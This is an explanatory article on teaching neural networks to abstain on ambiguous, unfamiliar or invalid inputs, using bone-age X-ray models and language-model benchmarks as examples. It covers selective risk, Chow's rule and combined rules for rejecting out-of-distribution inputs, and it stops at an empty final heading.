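# Teaching neural networks to abstain on invalid inputs

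## What it means for a model to abstain

In machine learning, a model abstains when it returns no prediction for an input. Older papers call this a reject option, and many recent ones call it selective prediction. An ordinary neural network cannot abstain, because it is a series of arithmetic operations that produces an output for any input in the right format. This includes invalid inputs, meaning those for which the task defines no correct answer, such as a question with a false premise or a photograph of a foot sent to a network that reads X-rays of hands.

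### How a network learns to predict

Estimating bone age from hand X-rays is a good example because the task is simple to state. A child's bone age measures how mature the bones are, which may be ahead of or behind the child's actual age. Doctors estimate it by comparing an X-ray of the child's hand with an atlas of typical images at different ages. They use it to diagnose and treat a range of hormonal and growth disorders (Martin, Calder and colleagues, 2022, *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination*). The correct answer is slightly uncertain. When six raters independently read the same 200 X-rays, their ratings had a standard deviation of 0.68 years.

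Those 200 images were the test set of a contest that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) ran in 2017. According to *A Review Paper about Deep Learning for Medical Image Analysis*, contestants also received 12,611 images for training and 1,425 for validation. The organisers ranked entries by mean absolute error in months.

In supervised training, each example is a pair (x, y). Here x is a hand X-ray and y is the age, in months, that a doctor assigned to it. The network is a function f with a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures the error of each prediction. If the loss is the absolute error, predicting 130 months for a child rated at 120 gives a loss of 10. Training passes over the examples many times, adjusting the weights to lower the average loss. Every example is a hand X-ray with an age attached, so training never penalises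 the network for predicting an age for any other kind of input.

*Probing an AI regression model for hand bone age determination* describes one such network. Its first part, already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, reduces an X-ray of 299 by 299 pixels to 2,048 numbers, called features. Three further layers, of 1,000, 1,000 and 100 elements, turn the features into a single age. On 100 test X-rays, with skeletal ages from 15 to 216 months, the predictions differed from the reference by 0.68 years on average, making the network about as accurate as a typical radiologist.

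A model that outputs a number in this way performs regression, while one that picks an item from a fixed list performs classification. Either approach can estimate skeletal age, and *Automated Skeletal Bone Age Assessment with Two-Stage Convolutional Transformer Network* mentions a team that built one network of each kind. The difference matters for abstention because it determines the possible outputs. In *Report of clinical bone age assessment using deep learning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2021) ended their regression network in a single neuron that replaces any negative value with zero, so every possible output is an age of zero or more.

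A classifier might instead sort X-rays into age bands. It computes a raw score z for each band, and a function called softmax converts the n scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

With three bands and raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest, 0.67, is the softmax confidence, and the matching band is the prediction. The formula doesn't guarantee that this prediction has a 67% chance of being right, though people often read it that way. Raw scores of −8, −9 and −10 give exactly the same three probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. An image that scores badly on every band can therefore get the same confidence as a clean X-ray.

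### A skeletal age for a flower

Yi, Arun and colleagues (2021), in *Can AI distinguish a bone radiograph from photos of flowers or cars?*, tested how a free web application that estimates skeletal age handles invalid images. The application was built on a winning network from the RSNA contest, and on hand X-rays that network was off by only about 4.3 months on average. The team gave the application 50 children's hand X-rays and 350 invalid images: 50 each of children's elbows, adult chests, street numbers, faces, flowers, cars and houses. It returned a skeletal age for all 400 and issued no warning, taking about 1.1 seconds per image regardless of what the image showed.

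Yi and colleagues checked whether a network trained on hands had learned something useful about other bones, which would make an answer for an elbow more reasonable than one for a car. For the elbows, the mean prediction was 5.2 years, while the children's mean calendar age was 10.3. For another 50 chest X-rays, all from children between 1 and 5 years old, the mean prediction was 11.2 years, and 49 of the 50 predictions were above 5. Calendar age is only a stand-in for skeletal age, but errors this large leave little doubt that the predictions were unreliable. The study covers a single application, and the team noted that a commercial version might include a check on its inputs. Still, the mathematics gives reason to expect this result. As Hasan, Abdar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks*, an ordinary trained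 network produces a score for any input with the same dimensions as its training data, whether or not that score is reliable.

### The selective predictor

The standard remedy is to give the network a partner. A selective predictor is a pair of functions (f, g). The predictor f works as before. The gate g takes the same input and returns 1 to accept it or 0 to reject it, and the pair then behaves as follows, with the symbol ⊥ standing for an abstention:

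(f, g)(x) = f(x) if g(x) = 1, and ⊥ if g(x) = 0

Most gates compute a score for the input and compare it with a threshold, but authors differ on whether a high or low score means acceptance. Hasan and colleagues accept an input when its score is at or above the threshold, whereas Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, defines the general gate to accept low scores. In what follows, a high score means acceptance.

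BoneXpert, a program that more than 200 hospitals use to read skeletal age, abstains when an image fails certain checks, although its developers set the limits by hand, whereas a network would learn them. According to Martin and colleagues, whose team includes the program's maker, it discards any bone whose shape or density looks abnormal, or whose estimated age is too far from the average of the rest. If fewer than eight bones remain, it withholds the skeletal age and reports "hand not found". It also rejects images that are too blurred or too sharp, and images of nearly mature hands in which it cannot use the radius, the forearm bone that keeps changing longest.

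Two quantities describe how a selective predictor performs. Coverage is the share of inputs that it answers:

φ(f, g) = E[g(X)]

Selective risk is its average loss on those inputs:

R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / φ(f, g)

E is the average over the population from which an input X and its correct answer Y come. Multiplying by g(X) in the numerator sets the loss to zero on every rejected input, and dividing by the coverage gives the average loss over the accepted inputs. If the gate rejects every input, the coverage is zero and the selective risk is undefined.

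With a finite set of examples, plain averages replace the expectations. The following ten hand X-rays, with invented figures, show the calculation.

| X-ray | Doctor's rating (months) | Prediction (months) | Absolute error | Gate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 147 | 3 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 96 | 100 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 132 | 130 | 2 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 60 | 65 | 5 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 174 | 168 | 6 | 0.80 |
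| 6 | 84 | 88 | 4 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 120 | 129 | 9 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 36 | 43 | 7 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 108 | 128 | 20 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 48 | 78 | 30 | 0.22 |

Without a gate, the errors add up to 90 months over ten X-rays, so the risk is 9.0 months at 100% coverage. A threshold of 0.50 rejects X-rays 9 and 10, which lowers coverage to 80%. The errors on the accepted X-rays sum to 40 months, so the formula gives a risk of (40/10) / 0.8 = 5.0 months. A threshold of 0.70 accepts six X-rays with a total error of 24 months, for a risk of 4.0 months at 60% coverage. At 0.90, three X-rays remain and the risk is 3.0 months.

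Plotting risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, which shows how risk changes with each further abstention. Abstaining more does not always lower the risk. If the gate accepted only X-rays 1 and 2, the risk would be 3.5 months, higher than with three accepted, because X-ray 3 has the smallest error in the table but only the third-highest score. The score has to rank the inputs correctly, but it does not have to be a true probability.

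### From magnetic ink to deep networks

The idea began with machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) designed a recogniser with one channel for each character and a separate channel for rejection. It was meant to read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents, where rejecting a smudged digit is better than misreading it. Chow returned to the trade-off between errors and rejections in a 1970 paper, and *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), a collection edited by Ashok Agrawala, reprints both papers. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) gave the terms coverage and risk their present form in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, where they asked which combinations of the two a learning algorithm can achieve. Their gate could also return a value between 0 and 1, the probability of accepting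 the input.

Geifman and El-Yaniv brought the framework to deep learning in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They took a network already trained to sort small photographs into the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset and, without changing it, used its softmax confidence as the gate's score. They used half of about 10,000 held-out images to choose thresholds that would keep the error rate below a target with 99.9% probability, then measured the results on the other half. The error rate was about 6.5% when the network answered every image, 4.9% at 96% coverage, 1.5% at 85%, and 0.9% at 79%.

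The same definitions are still used, and they also apply to numerical predictions. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) applies them to forecasts, with ⊥ denoting a forecast that the model withholds.

### Where to build abstention in

Geifman and El-Yaniv set a confidence threshold on a finished model, below which it abstains. This approach takes the least computation because it needs no retraining, and Hasan and colleagues found that most papers in their survey use it. However, it can only be as good as the confidence score. Rabanser notes that softmax confidence tends to be too high on ambiguous and unrecognisable inputs, which are among those where abstaining matters most.

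Developers can also add an output for abstention and train it with the rest of the model. In a classifier, this may be one more class, and the model abstains whenever that class gets the highest score. Another design adds a second branch to the network to control abstention. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) does this for both classification and regression. Its loss function penalizes coverage below a target, because the network could otherwise lower its loss on accepted inputs by rejecting nearly everything difficult.

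Unlike other networks, a language model can abstain in an ordinary sentence, such as "I don't know", because its vocabulary already contains the words it needs. It produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one, and developers can instead reserve a special abstention token to mean "no answer". In both cases the model uses the same output to answer or abstain, so it doesn't need a separate component to decide whether to withhold a prediction. Abstentions in free wording are harder to count, though, since someone has to decide whether a hedged or partial reply is an answer.

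### Two ways to fail

A model that can abstain may still answer an input it should have declined, for example by giving a skeletal age for a flower. This error is a false negative, because abstention is the positive class. The model may also decline an input it should have answered, which is called over-abstention.

BoneXpert shows what over-abstention looks like in practice. Of the 14,036 RSNA images also used to train it, the program rejected 59 for having too few usable bones, 80 for being too sharp and 4 for lacking a usable radius, which leaves a coverage of about 99%. The 59 hands had abnormal bones, a wrong pose or poor image quality, so declining them seems reasonable. The 80 overly sharp images had been through heavy edge enhancement, and Martin and colleagues write that milder processing would eliminate such rejections. A user can also switch off the sharpness check and accept a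 somewhat less accurate reading, so whether the program should have answered depends on how much accuracy the user requires.

Coverage and selective risk do not capture false negatives on invalid inputs. Coverage counts a flower like any other input, so answering it raises coverage. Selective risk requires a correct answer Y, and a flower has no skeletal age from which to compute a loss. An evaluator who leaves such images out gets the same risk whether the model answers all of them or none. The CIFAR-10 results do not measure these errors either, because every photograph belonged to one of the ten classes.

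Abstention recall measures how often a model abstains when it should. The web application that Yi and colleagues tested abstained on none of the 350 inputs it should have rejected. A gate that rejected every image, including valid images of hands, would have scored 350 out of 350, so abstention recall means little without a measure of over-abstention.

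## Ambiguous, unfamiliar and invalid inputs

Measuring abstention recall requires a list of the inputs on which a model should abstain. The main reasons to include an input are that it is ambiguous (several answers are likely), unfamiliar (it is unlike the training data) or invalid (the task defines no correct answer for it). These properties can overlap. For a network that reads hand X-rays, an X-ray of a foot is both unfamiliar and invalid.

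### Ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) divides abstentions into two kinds. It assumes that a true relationship h* gives, for each input, either the answer or the probability of each possible answer. A trained predictor h approximates h*, and the model should abstain wherever the two differ by more than some tolerance.

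Ambiguity rejection applies where the model cannot recover h* even with more training data. The input may not contain enough information to determine the answer, or the model may be too simple, as when a straight line has to separate two classes whose true boundary is curved. The second cause is a weakness of the model, so the term covers more than ambiguous inputs. Novelty rejection applies to inputs very different from the training examples, which may come from rare situations, broken sensors or deliberate attempts to mislead the model.

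Neither kind of rejection properly covers a flower sent to a bone-age network. The ideal rejector in this scheme measures the distance between h(x) and h*(x), but h*(x) doesn't exist for a flower. A novelty rejector might still catch the flower because it looks nothing like a hand, but that reason would no longer apply if flowers were common in the training data.

Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, treat invalid inputs separately. They write P(c | x) for the probability that input x truly belongs to class c, which gives two definitions:

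- x is ambiguous if P(c | x) > 0 for more than one class c.
- x is invalid if P(c | x) = 0 for every class c.

Whether an input is ambiguous or invalid depends on the task, not on any model. Unfamiliarity depends on the training set, so an ambiguous or invalid input may also be unfamiliar.

Weiss and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If a scan shows an implant, which is rare in the training data, the system could ask an expert for the diagnosis and later train on it. If an ordinary scan doesn't show enough for a diagnosis, the system could report a probability, which would help the patient decide whether to have more tests. If the image isn't an ultrasound scan at all, even a probability would be meaningless, and the system should refuse and raise an alert.

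The three cases also call for different detectors. Weiss and colleagues tested 16 detection methods on networks that classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. Their ambiguous images blended two classes, such as a 0 and a 7, and they put similar blends in the training set so that these images would not also be unfamiliar. For invalid inputs, they gave clothing to the digit networks and digits to the clothing networks. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a random problem image above a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

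| Method | Ambiguous digits | Clothing sent to digit network | Ambiguous clothing | Digits sent to clothing network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Distance from training examples | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Softmax entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes, so it is good at detecting ambiguity. The distance method compares the network's internal activations with those for training images of the predicted class. An autoencoder is a second network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar. The autoencoder trained on clothing failed to flag digits as unfamiliar, probably because it had learned to reconstruct complex images and so could easily reconstruct simple ones. All the invalid images in this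 experiment were also unfamiliar, so the high scores don't show that any method detects invalidity itself.

### Testing the definitions on hard cases

Martin and colleagues define the true bone age of a hand X-ray as the average rating of very many experts using the standard atlas. Blur makes the ratings vary more, but they still have an average, so a blurred X-ray is ambiguous. It becomes invalid only when the blur is so bad that experts can't make out the bones. There is no exact point at which this happens, but BoneXpert sets a limit. It computes a sharpness score from the edges of three bones in the palm and rejects images that score below 4. X-rays on film average 5 to 6.5.

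A strict definition of ambiguity would cover nearly every hand X-ray, since experts disagree about sharp images too. For numerical answers, it is therefore more useful to consider how widely the plausible answers spread. How much spread justifies abstaining depends on how harmful errors and abstentions are.

A hand X-ray from a scanner new to the network is valid, because experts can rate it as usual. It may be unfamiliar, but the network won't necessarily get it wrong. AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022) describes a test in which a bone-age network did well on images from an outside source but gave inconsistent answers after simple changes to the images. An inverted X-ray, with black and white swapped, is a clearer example of an unfamiliar but valid input, because inverting it again restores the original. BoneXpert nevertheless rejects inverted X-rays.

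An X-ray of a foot is invalid for this task because the atlas shows hands. The same image would be valid for a network that sorts X-rays by body part, so validity depends on the task. An X-ray of only part of a hand can also be valid for estimating bone age. Yi and colleagues mention earlier work in which networks accurately estimated it from the index finger alone.

Logarithms illustrate the difference between unfamiliar and invalid inputs. Suppose a network learns to compute the natural logarithm of numbers between 1 and 100. An input of 1,000 is unfamiliar but has a correct answer, about 6.91. An input of −2 is also unfamiliar, but it is invalid because it has no real logarithm. If the task allowed complex numbers, −2 would be valid, with a standard answer of about 0.69 + 3.14i. If the developers instead added many negative numbers to the training set, each paired with ⊥, −2 would become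 familiar but remain invalid.

With questions in words, the difficulty is often missing information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. The answer is 20 mg for a 4 kg dog and 150 mg for a 30 kg dog. The question is ambiguous because the dog has a weight, and therefore a correct dose, but the question doesn't determine it. An estimate in the middle of the range may be good enough for a blurred X-ray, but the dose for an average dog could harm a small one.

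A question with a false premise, such as "In which year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?", is invalid if the answer has to be a year, because Curie won only two. If the model can reply in free text, the question is arguably valid and the correct answer is to point out the false premise. Kirichenko and colleagues define an abstention as a response that avoids answering directly, which includes pointing out why the question is unanswerable.

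### How software testers define validity

Researchers who generate artificial images to find errors in deep-learning software need to decide which images are valid, because a wrong answer to a meaningless image reveals little about the software. A conventional program can check its inputs, as when a square-root function raises an error for a negative number. A neural network has no such check, so *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) uses human judgement. It counts an input as valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it a label from the task.

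Other testers use the training data to define validity. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) presents a method that generates inputs that are probable under a model of the training data, and treats these as the valid ones. A computer can check validity this way without human help, but this definition makes every sufficiently unusual input invalid.

Riccio and Tonella compared the two approaches, using two automatic validators based on autoencoders and 220 human assessors, with two people judging each image. Overall, the validators matched the human verdict 78% of the time. The disagreements included both kinds of error:

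- **Unfamiliar but valid.** One generator produced 100 black-and-white pictures of house numbers, while the training set contained colour photographs. One validator rejected them all and the other accepted a single picture. The two assessors agreed on 76 of the pictures and judged 46 of those valid. The one picture that a validator had accepted was among those that people judged invalid.
- **Familiar but invalid.** Another generator produced 20 images that were meant to resemble photographs of everyday objects. Both validators accepted all 20. The assessors agreed on only 10, and judged that 4 of those showed no real object. These images combined textures and shapes found in the training set into meaningless patchworks.

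The samples are small, but the errors come from the method itself, because an autoencoder measures how well it can reconstruct an image, not whether the image means anything. *TestifAI* (2026) describes a similar problem with another common measure of distance from normal images, which can give two altered versions of the same image equal scores even though only one is recognisable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many detectors don't measure unfamiliarity properly, because some measure the model's uncertainty instead and others measure distance in the model's internal features. Larger models and more data do not remove this mismatch.

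Human judgements of validity can confuse missing information with a lack of realism. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) worked with a company that looks for faults in power grids and adds artificial snow to photographs taken in South Korea to prepare for Canadian winters. They call one image invalid because a white-out hides the equipment, so even an expert couldn't find a fault. They call another invalid because the snowflakes make no sense, though that image may only be unrealistic. Riccio and Tonella distinguish realism from validity, since a digitally altered dog can look very strange and still be recognisable as a dog.

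Engineers of safety-critical systems also specify the conditions in which a system is meant to work. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies this to software that finds the runway in images taken during landing. In principle, an image can fall within the intended conditions but outside the training distribution, or the reverse. An image can also be valid but outside the intended conditions. For example, if the specification excludes night landings, a clear night-time image of a runway violates it, but the runway still has a correct position in the image.

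### Classifying unanswerable questions

AbstentionBench is a collection of 20 datasets for testing whether language models abstain when they should. The models tested in 2025 often failed to do so. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted its questions into six scenarios, and the last column of the table below shows how each scenario fits the three reasons for abstaining.

| Scenario | Type of question | Reason to abstain |
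|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | No agreed answer exists, and more detail wouldn't help | Usually ambiguous: one answer may be true, but nobody knows which |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Invalid |
| Stale | The question concerns events after the model's training | Unfamiliar |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views or experience | Ambiguous |
| Underspecified context | The background lacks a necessary fact | Ambiguous or invalid |
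| Underspecified intent | It isn't clear what the user is asking | Ambiguous |

Kirichenko and colleagues note that the scenarios overlap and don't cover everything. Underspecified context is the hardest to classify. In the question about the dog, the missing fact exists. But the benchmark also includes maths and science problems from which Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question. If all that remains of a story problem is a question about how many apples someone has left, the question is invalid because there is no real person whose apples one could count. It also looks familiar because its wording comes from an ordinary exercise.

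*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) divides the reasons to abstain into those that come from the query, the model's knowledge and human values. It represents these with three functions, each with values from 0 to 1. Answerability, a(x), depends only on the query x. Confidence, c(x, y), depends on the model and its proposed response y. The third function, h, measures agreement with human values. The system abstains fully if any of the three is 0 and answers fully if all are 1, and the designer decides how to combine values in between. Refusals on grounds of harm belong to h and are a separate subject, because a harmful question can still be answerable.

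This scheme groups ambiguous and invalid questions under answerability, so it doesn't distinguish between them. It does separate two things that matter for training, whether a question has a determinable answer and whether a particular model is likely to give it.

### Labels that depend on the input and labels that depend on the model

To teach a model to abstain by example, developers need inputs labelled ⊥. They can run the model on questions with known answers and assign ⊥ to the ones it gets wrong. Wen and colleagues describe a dataset made this way, in which "I don't know" replaces a language model's wrong or uncertain responses. Developers can also collect invalid inputs and label them ⊥ without running any model.

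Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make the case for focusing on the model's errors. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs it gets right, where Ω(x) is the correct answer:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

They think a monitor should reject anything outside this set. They argue that "out of distribution" is too vague to be a good target. When they doubled the brightness of test photographs, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. Rejecting all the brightened images as unfamiliar would have discarded mostly correct answers. Scope is clearly defined, and anyone with labelled data can measure it.

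However, as Guérin and colleagues acknowledge, scope differs from model to model. Suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 valid questions wrong, and its developers label those 300 ⊥. Its successor gets only 120 wrong, 100 of which were among the original 300. Training the new model on the old labels would teach it to abstain on 200 questions it can answer, and to answer 20 that it gets wrong. The developers would have to run the new model on the questions and label them again. This is less of a problem for a gate that serves a single finished model, since that model's errors stay the same.

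Labels for invalid inputs don't become outdated in this way. An invalid input is outside the scope of every model that always answers, because it has no correct answer. Setting Ω(x) to ⊥ for such inputs makes abstaining the correct output, so developers can train on it like any other label. For example, a flower paired with ⊥ is a correct training example for a bone-age network, however accurate the network is.

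Unfamiliar inputs are a poor source of ⊥ labels, since adding them to the training set makes them familiar. If an unfamiliar input is valid, like the ultrasound scan with an implant, it is usually better to get the correct answer from an expert and train on that. Ambiguity, like invalidity, is a property of the input, but whether an ambiguous input should get the label ⊥ depends on how much uncertainty the user will accept.

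Labelling from the input alone can still go wrong. People disagree about which inputs are valid, and Riccio and Tonella's assessors gave conflicting verdicts on about a quarter of the house-number images. Facts also change, so a question with no known answer may later get one. Some benchmark labels also depend on the model. For one dataset of questions about current facts, Kirichenko and colleagues count a question as unanswerable if its answer has changed since the latest date covered by the models' training data, so the label could be wrong for a newer model.

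Model-based labels are still useful for valid questions, because the question alone does not show whether a particular model can answer it correctly. Wen and colleagues also cite evidence that training a language model to state facts absent from its original training data makes it more likely to generate false ones. One remedy is to replace the training answers that contain those unfamiliar facts with "I don't know". For invalid inputs, the main work is collecting the examples. Yi and colleagues suggest training networks to identify the body part in an X-ray before estimating bone age, which would require labelled examples of both suitable and unsuitable X-rays. Developers could reuse those images for every later bone-age network, as long as the task stayed the same.

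## When abstaining is the better choice

A model should abstain on an input when answering would cause a greater loss, on average, than abstaining. To apply this principle, one needs the loss for each outcome and the probability that each answer is correct. Chow's 1970 paper on errors and rejections gives the best rule for ambiguous inputs. Later researchers extended it to out-of-distribution inputs, for which the probabilities are much harder to obtain.

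### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and an abstention costs d. Let pₖ(x) be the probability that class k is the correct answer for input x. A model that answers k is wrong with probability 1 − pₖ(x), so this is the expected cost of that answer. The cheapest answer is the most probable class, and its expected cost is 1 − max p(x), where max p(x) is the highest class probability. The model should therefore abstain when

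1 − max p(x) > d

This is Chow's rule. It amounts to a gate whose score is max p(x) and whose threshold is 1 − d.

For the X-ray with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for three age bands, the best answer has an expected cost of 0.33. If asking a radiologist costs a fifth as much as a wrong answer, d is 0.2 and the model should abstain. If d is 0.4, it should answer. The cost of abstaining can also vary between inputs, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with d(x) in place of d. With two classes, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a model should never abstain if d is 0.5 or more. Some tests of language models set a confidence threshold t instead of a cost. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this is the same rule with d = 1 − t.

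Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says they can't be known exactly in practice. But small errors often don't change the decision. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if d is 0.2, the model only has to know whether the probability is above 0.8, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

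Chow's rule also assumes that test inputs come from the same source as the training data, because the model can learn probabilities only for that source. With the true probabilities, the rule would handle invalid inputs perfectly. Every class has a probability of zero for a flower, so 1 − max p(x) is 1, and the model should abstain whenever d is less than 1. But softmax forces the network's probabilities to sum to 1, so the network cannot give every class a probability of zero, even when every answer is wrong.

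### Adding inputs from another source

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for test data that mix ordinary inputs, which come from the training source, with OOD inputs. They attach a cost to three outcomes:

- a wrong answer on an ordinary input costs 1 − c_in − c_out
- an abstention on an ordinary input costs c_in
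- any answer on an OOD input costs c_out

Abstaining on an OOD input carries no penalty. The developer chooses c_in and c_out, taking into account how common OOD inputs are and how much harm each outcome does.

Let P_in(x) be the probability density of x among ordinary inputs, meaning roughly how often inputs like x occur there, and let P_out(x) be its density among OOD inputs. Abstaining on x then contributes c_in · P_in(x) to the total cost. Giving the most probable answer contributes

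(1 − c_in − c_out) · P_in(x) · (1 − max p(x)) + c_out · P_out(x)

where max p(x) now refers to the class probabilities among ordinary inputs. The model should abstain when answering costs more. Dividing both sides by P_in(x) gives the combined rule, which is to abstain when

(1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − max p(x)) + c_out · P_out(x)/P_in(x) > c_in

The first term is the expected loss from picking the wrong class. The second is the loss from answering an input that may not be ordinary, and it grows with the density ratio P_out(x)/P_in(x). If P_in(x) is zero, x never occurs among ordinary inputs and the model should always abstain.

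Setting c_out to zero removes the second term and leaves Chow's rule, with d = c_in/(1 − c_in). If c_in and c_out sum to 1, wrong answers on ordinary inputs carry no penalty and the first term disappears. The model then uses density-based rejection, abstaining when the density ratio exceeds c_in/c_out.

The two special cases, Chow's rule and density-based rejection, can give opposite decisions for the same input. Narasimhan and colleagues illustrate this with inputs along a line, most of them near the boundary between two classes. Chow's rule rejects inputs near the boundary because either class is plausible there. Density-based rejection accepts those inputs because they are common, and rejects inputs far from the boundary, where the classifier is most confident but training examples are rare.

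The table below applies the combined rule with c_in = 0.2 and c_out = 0.3, which leaves a weight of 0.5 for wrong answers. The model abstains when the loss from answering exceeds 0.2.

| Confidence, max p(x) | Density ratio | Cost of answering | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.7 | 0.010 + 0.210 = 0.220 | Abstain |
| 55% | 0 | 0.225 + 0 = 0.225 | Abstain |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.050 + 0.030 = 0.080 | Answer |
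| 75% | 0.3 | 0.125 + 0.090 = 0.215 | Abstain |

The model abstains on the input it classifies with 98% confidence because that input may well be OOD. If half of all test inputs were OOD, a density ratio of 0.7 would mean a 41% chance that this one was. The input classified with 55% confidence is certainly in-distribution, but the model abstains because its class is too ambiguous. In the last row, the model abstains because of its combined doubt about the class and about whether the input is OOD, though neither doubt would justify abstaining alone.

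With these penalties, the combined rule sets a confidence threshold of 0.6 + 0.6 × the density ratio, so the threshold varies by input. An input that is certainly ordinary needs at least 60% confidence, and the network abstains on any input with a density ratio above 0.67, however confident it is.

The rule applies the penalty c_out to every answer to an OOD input, even a correct one. If P_out included clear hand X-rays from a new scanner, the rule would discourage the model from answering them. The rule suits invalid inputs better because no answer to them can be correct, and the derivation allows P_out to consist only of invalid inputs.

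### A class the network has never seen

An open-set problem is one in which the test data include a class that was absent from the training data. Suppose a network learns to sort X-rays into hands and feet, and a hospital also sends it elbows. Even a perfectly trained network can only learn how probable each class is among hands and feet:

p_in(hand | x) = p(hand | x) / (1 − p(elbow | x))

The division makes the probabilities of the known classes sum to 1, which removes all information about the elbow. The following two images get the same confidence (the figures are invented).

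| Image | True probability of hand | Foot | Elbow | Network's confidence in "hand" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Two inputs can have the same softmax confidence even when the model should answer one and abstain on the other. A gate that uses only this confidence has to treat them alike. Narasimhan and colleagues give an example where all the known classes are equally probable. With nine known classes, each gets a confidence of 1/9, or about 0.11, whether the chance that the input belongs to an unseen tenth class is 1% or 99%.

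They analyse the case where c_in and c_out add up to 1, so only separating known from unseen classes matters. The best rule is to abstain when the true probability of the unseen class exceeds a limit that depends on the costs and on how common that class is. They show that this is the same as abstaining when the softmax confidence is too high, the reverse of the usual practice. This is because, if the true probability of "hand" stays fixed while that of "elbow" rises, the division above makes the network more confident in "hand". However, the limit on confidence differs for each input, so high confidence does not generally indicate an unseen class.

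The proof that fixed thresholds can fail uses the example with equally probable known classes. Suppose there are nine. If the threshold is 1/9 or lower, the gate accepts every input, but the unseen class could be almost certain each time, in which case the model should always have abstained. If the threshold is above 1/9, the gate rejects every input, even though the unseen class could be almost impossible each time. So for any threshold, some possible data would make the gate's decisions wrong.

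On typical data, a confidence threshold can still catch some invalid inputs, because networks are often less confident on images of unseen classes. In tests by Weiss and colleagues, softmax entropy detected invalid images much better than guessing.

Narasimhan and colleagues' experiments had mixed results. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, softmax confidence was barely useful for detecting OOD images. It scored from 0.49 to 0.63 on five collections of them, where guessing would score 0.5. With a network trained on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, they measured the combined penalty for wrong answers and accepted OOD images over all rates of abstention. Plain softmax confidence did better than one of their two versions of the combined rule on all eight OOD collections, and better than both on three. Their rule is optimal only with the true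 density ratio, which they had to estimate.

### Estimating the density ratio

Developers rarely know P_out, because they cannot foresee every unusual input. They can instead replace the density ratio with a score that requires only ordinary inputs, such as one based on the size of the network's internal features. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) notes that many gates already use scores of this kind. How well the resulting rule works depends on the quality of the score. Narasimhan and colleagues report that with poor estimates their rule often did worse than an earlier method that used the same scores in a different formula.

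The other remedy is to collect unlabelled inputs after deployment. These "wild" inputs are a mixture, with a share m of ordinary inputs and the rest OOD. A network trained to distinguish wild inputs from ordinary ones can estimate the ratio of their densities, P_wild(x)/P_in(x). Since P_wild = m · P_in + (1 − m) · P_out, the ratio that the rule requires is

P_out(x)/P_in(x) = (P_wild(x)/P_in(x) − m) / (1 − m)

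To find m, the developers choose some inputs that are certainly ordinary. P_out is zero for these inputs, so P_wild/P_in equals m, and the developers average the network's estimates of this ratio to get m. For example, if m is 0.1 and the estimated ratio for an input is 0.73, the corrected ratio is (0.73 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.7.

Training on wild data works best when future OOD inputs resemble the wild ones. On CIFAR-100, Narasimhan and colleagues compared this method with their two versions that needed no OOD inputs. When the wild and test OOD images came from the same collection, training on wild data performed best in five of seven tests, even though only 10% of the wild images were OOD. When they came from different collections, it performed best in only three of ten.

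### Guarantees for arbitrary test inputs

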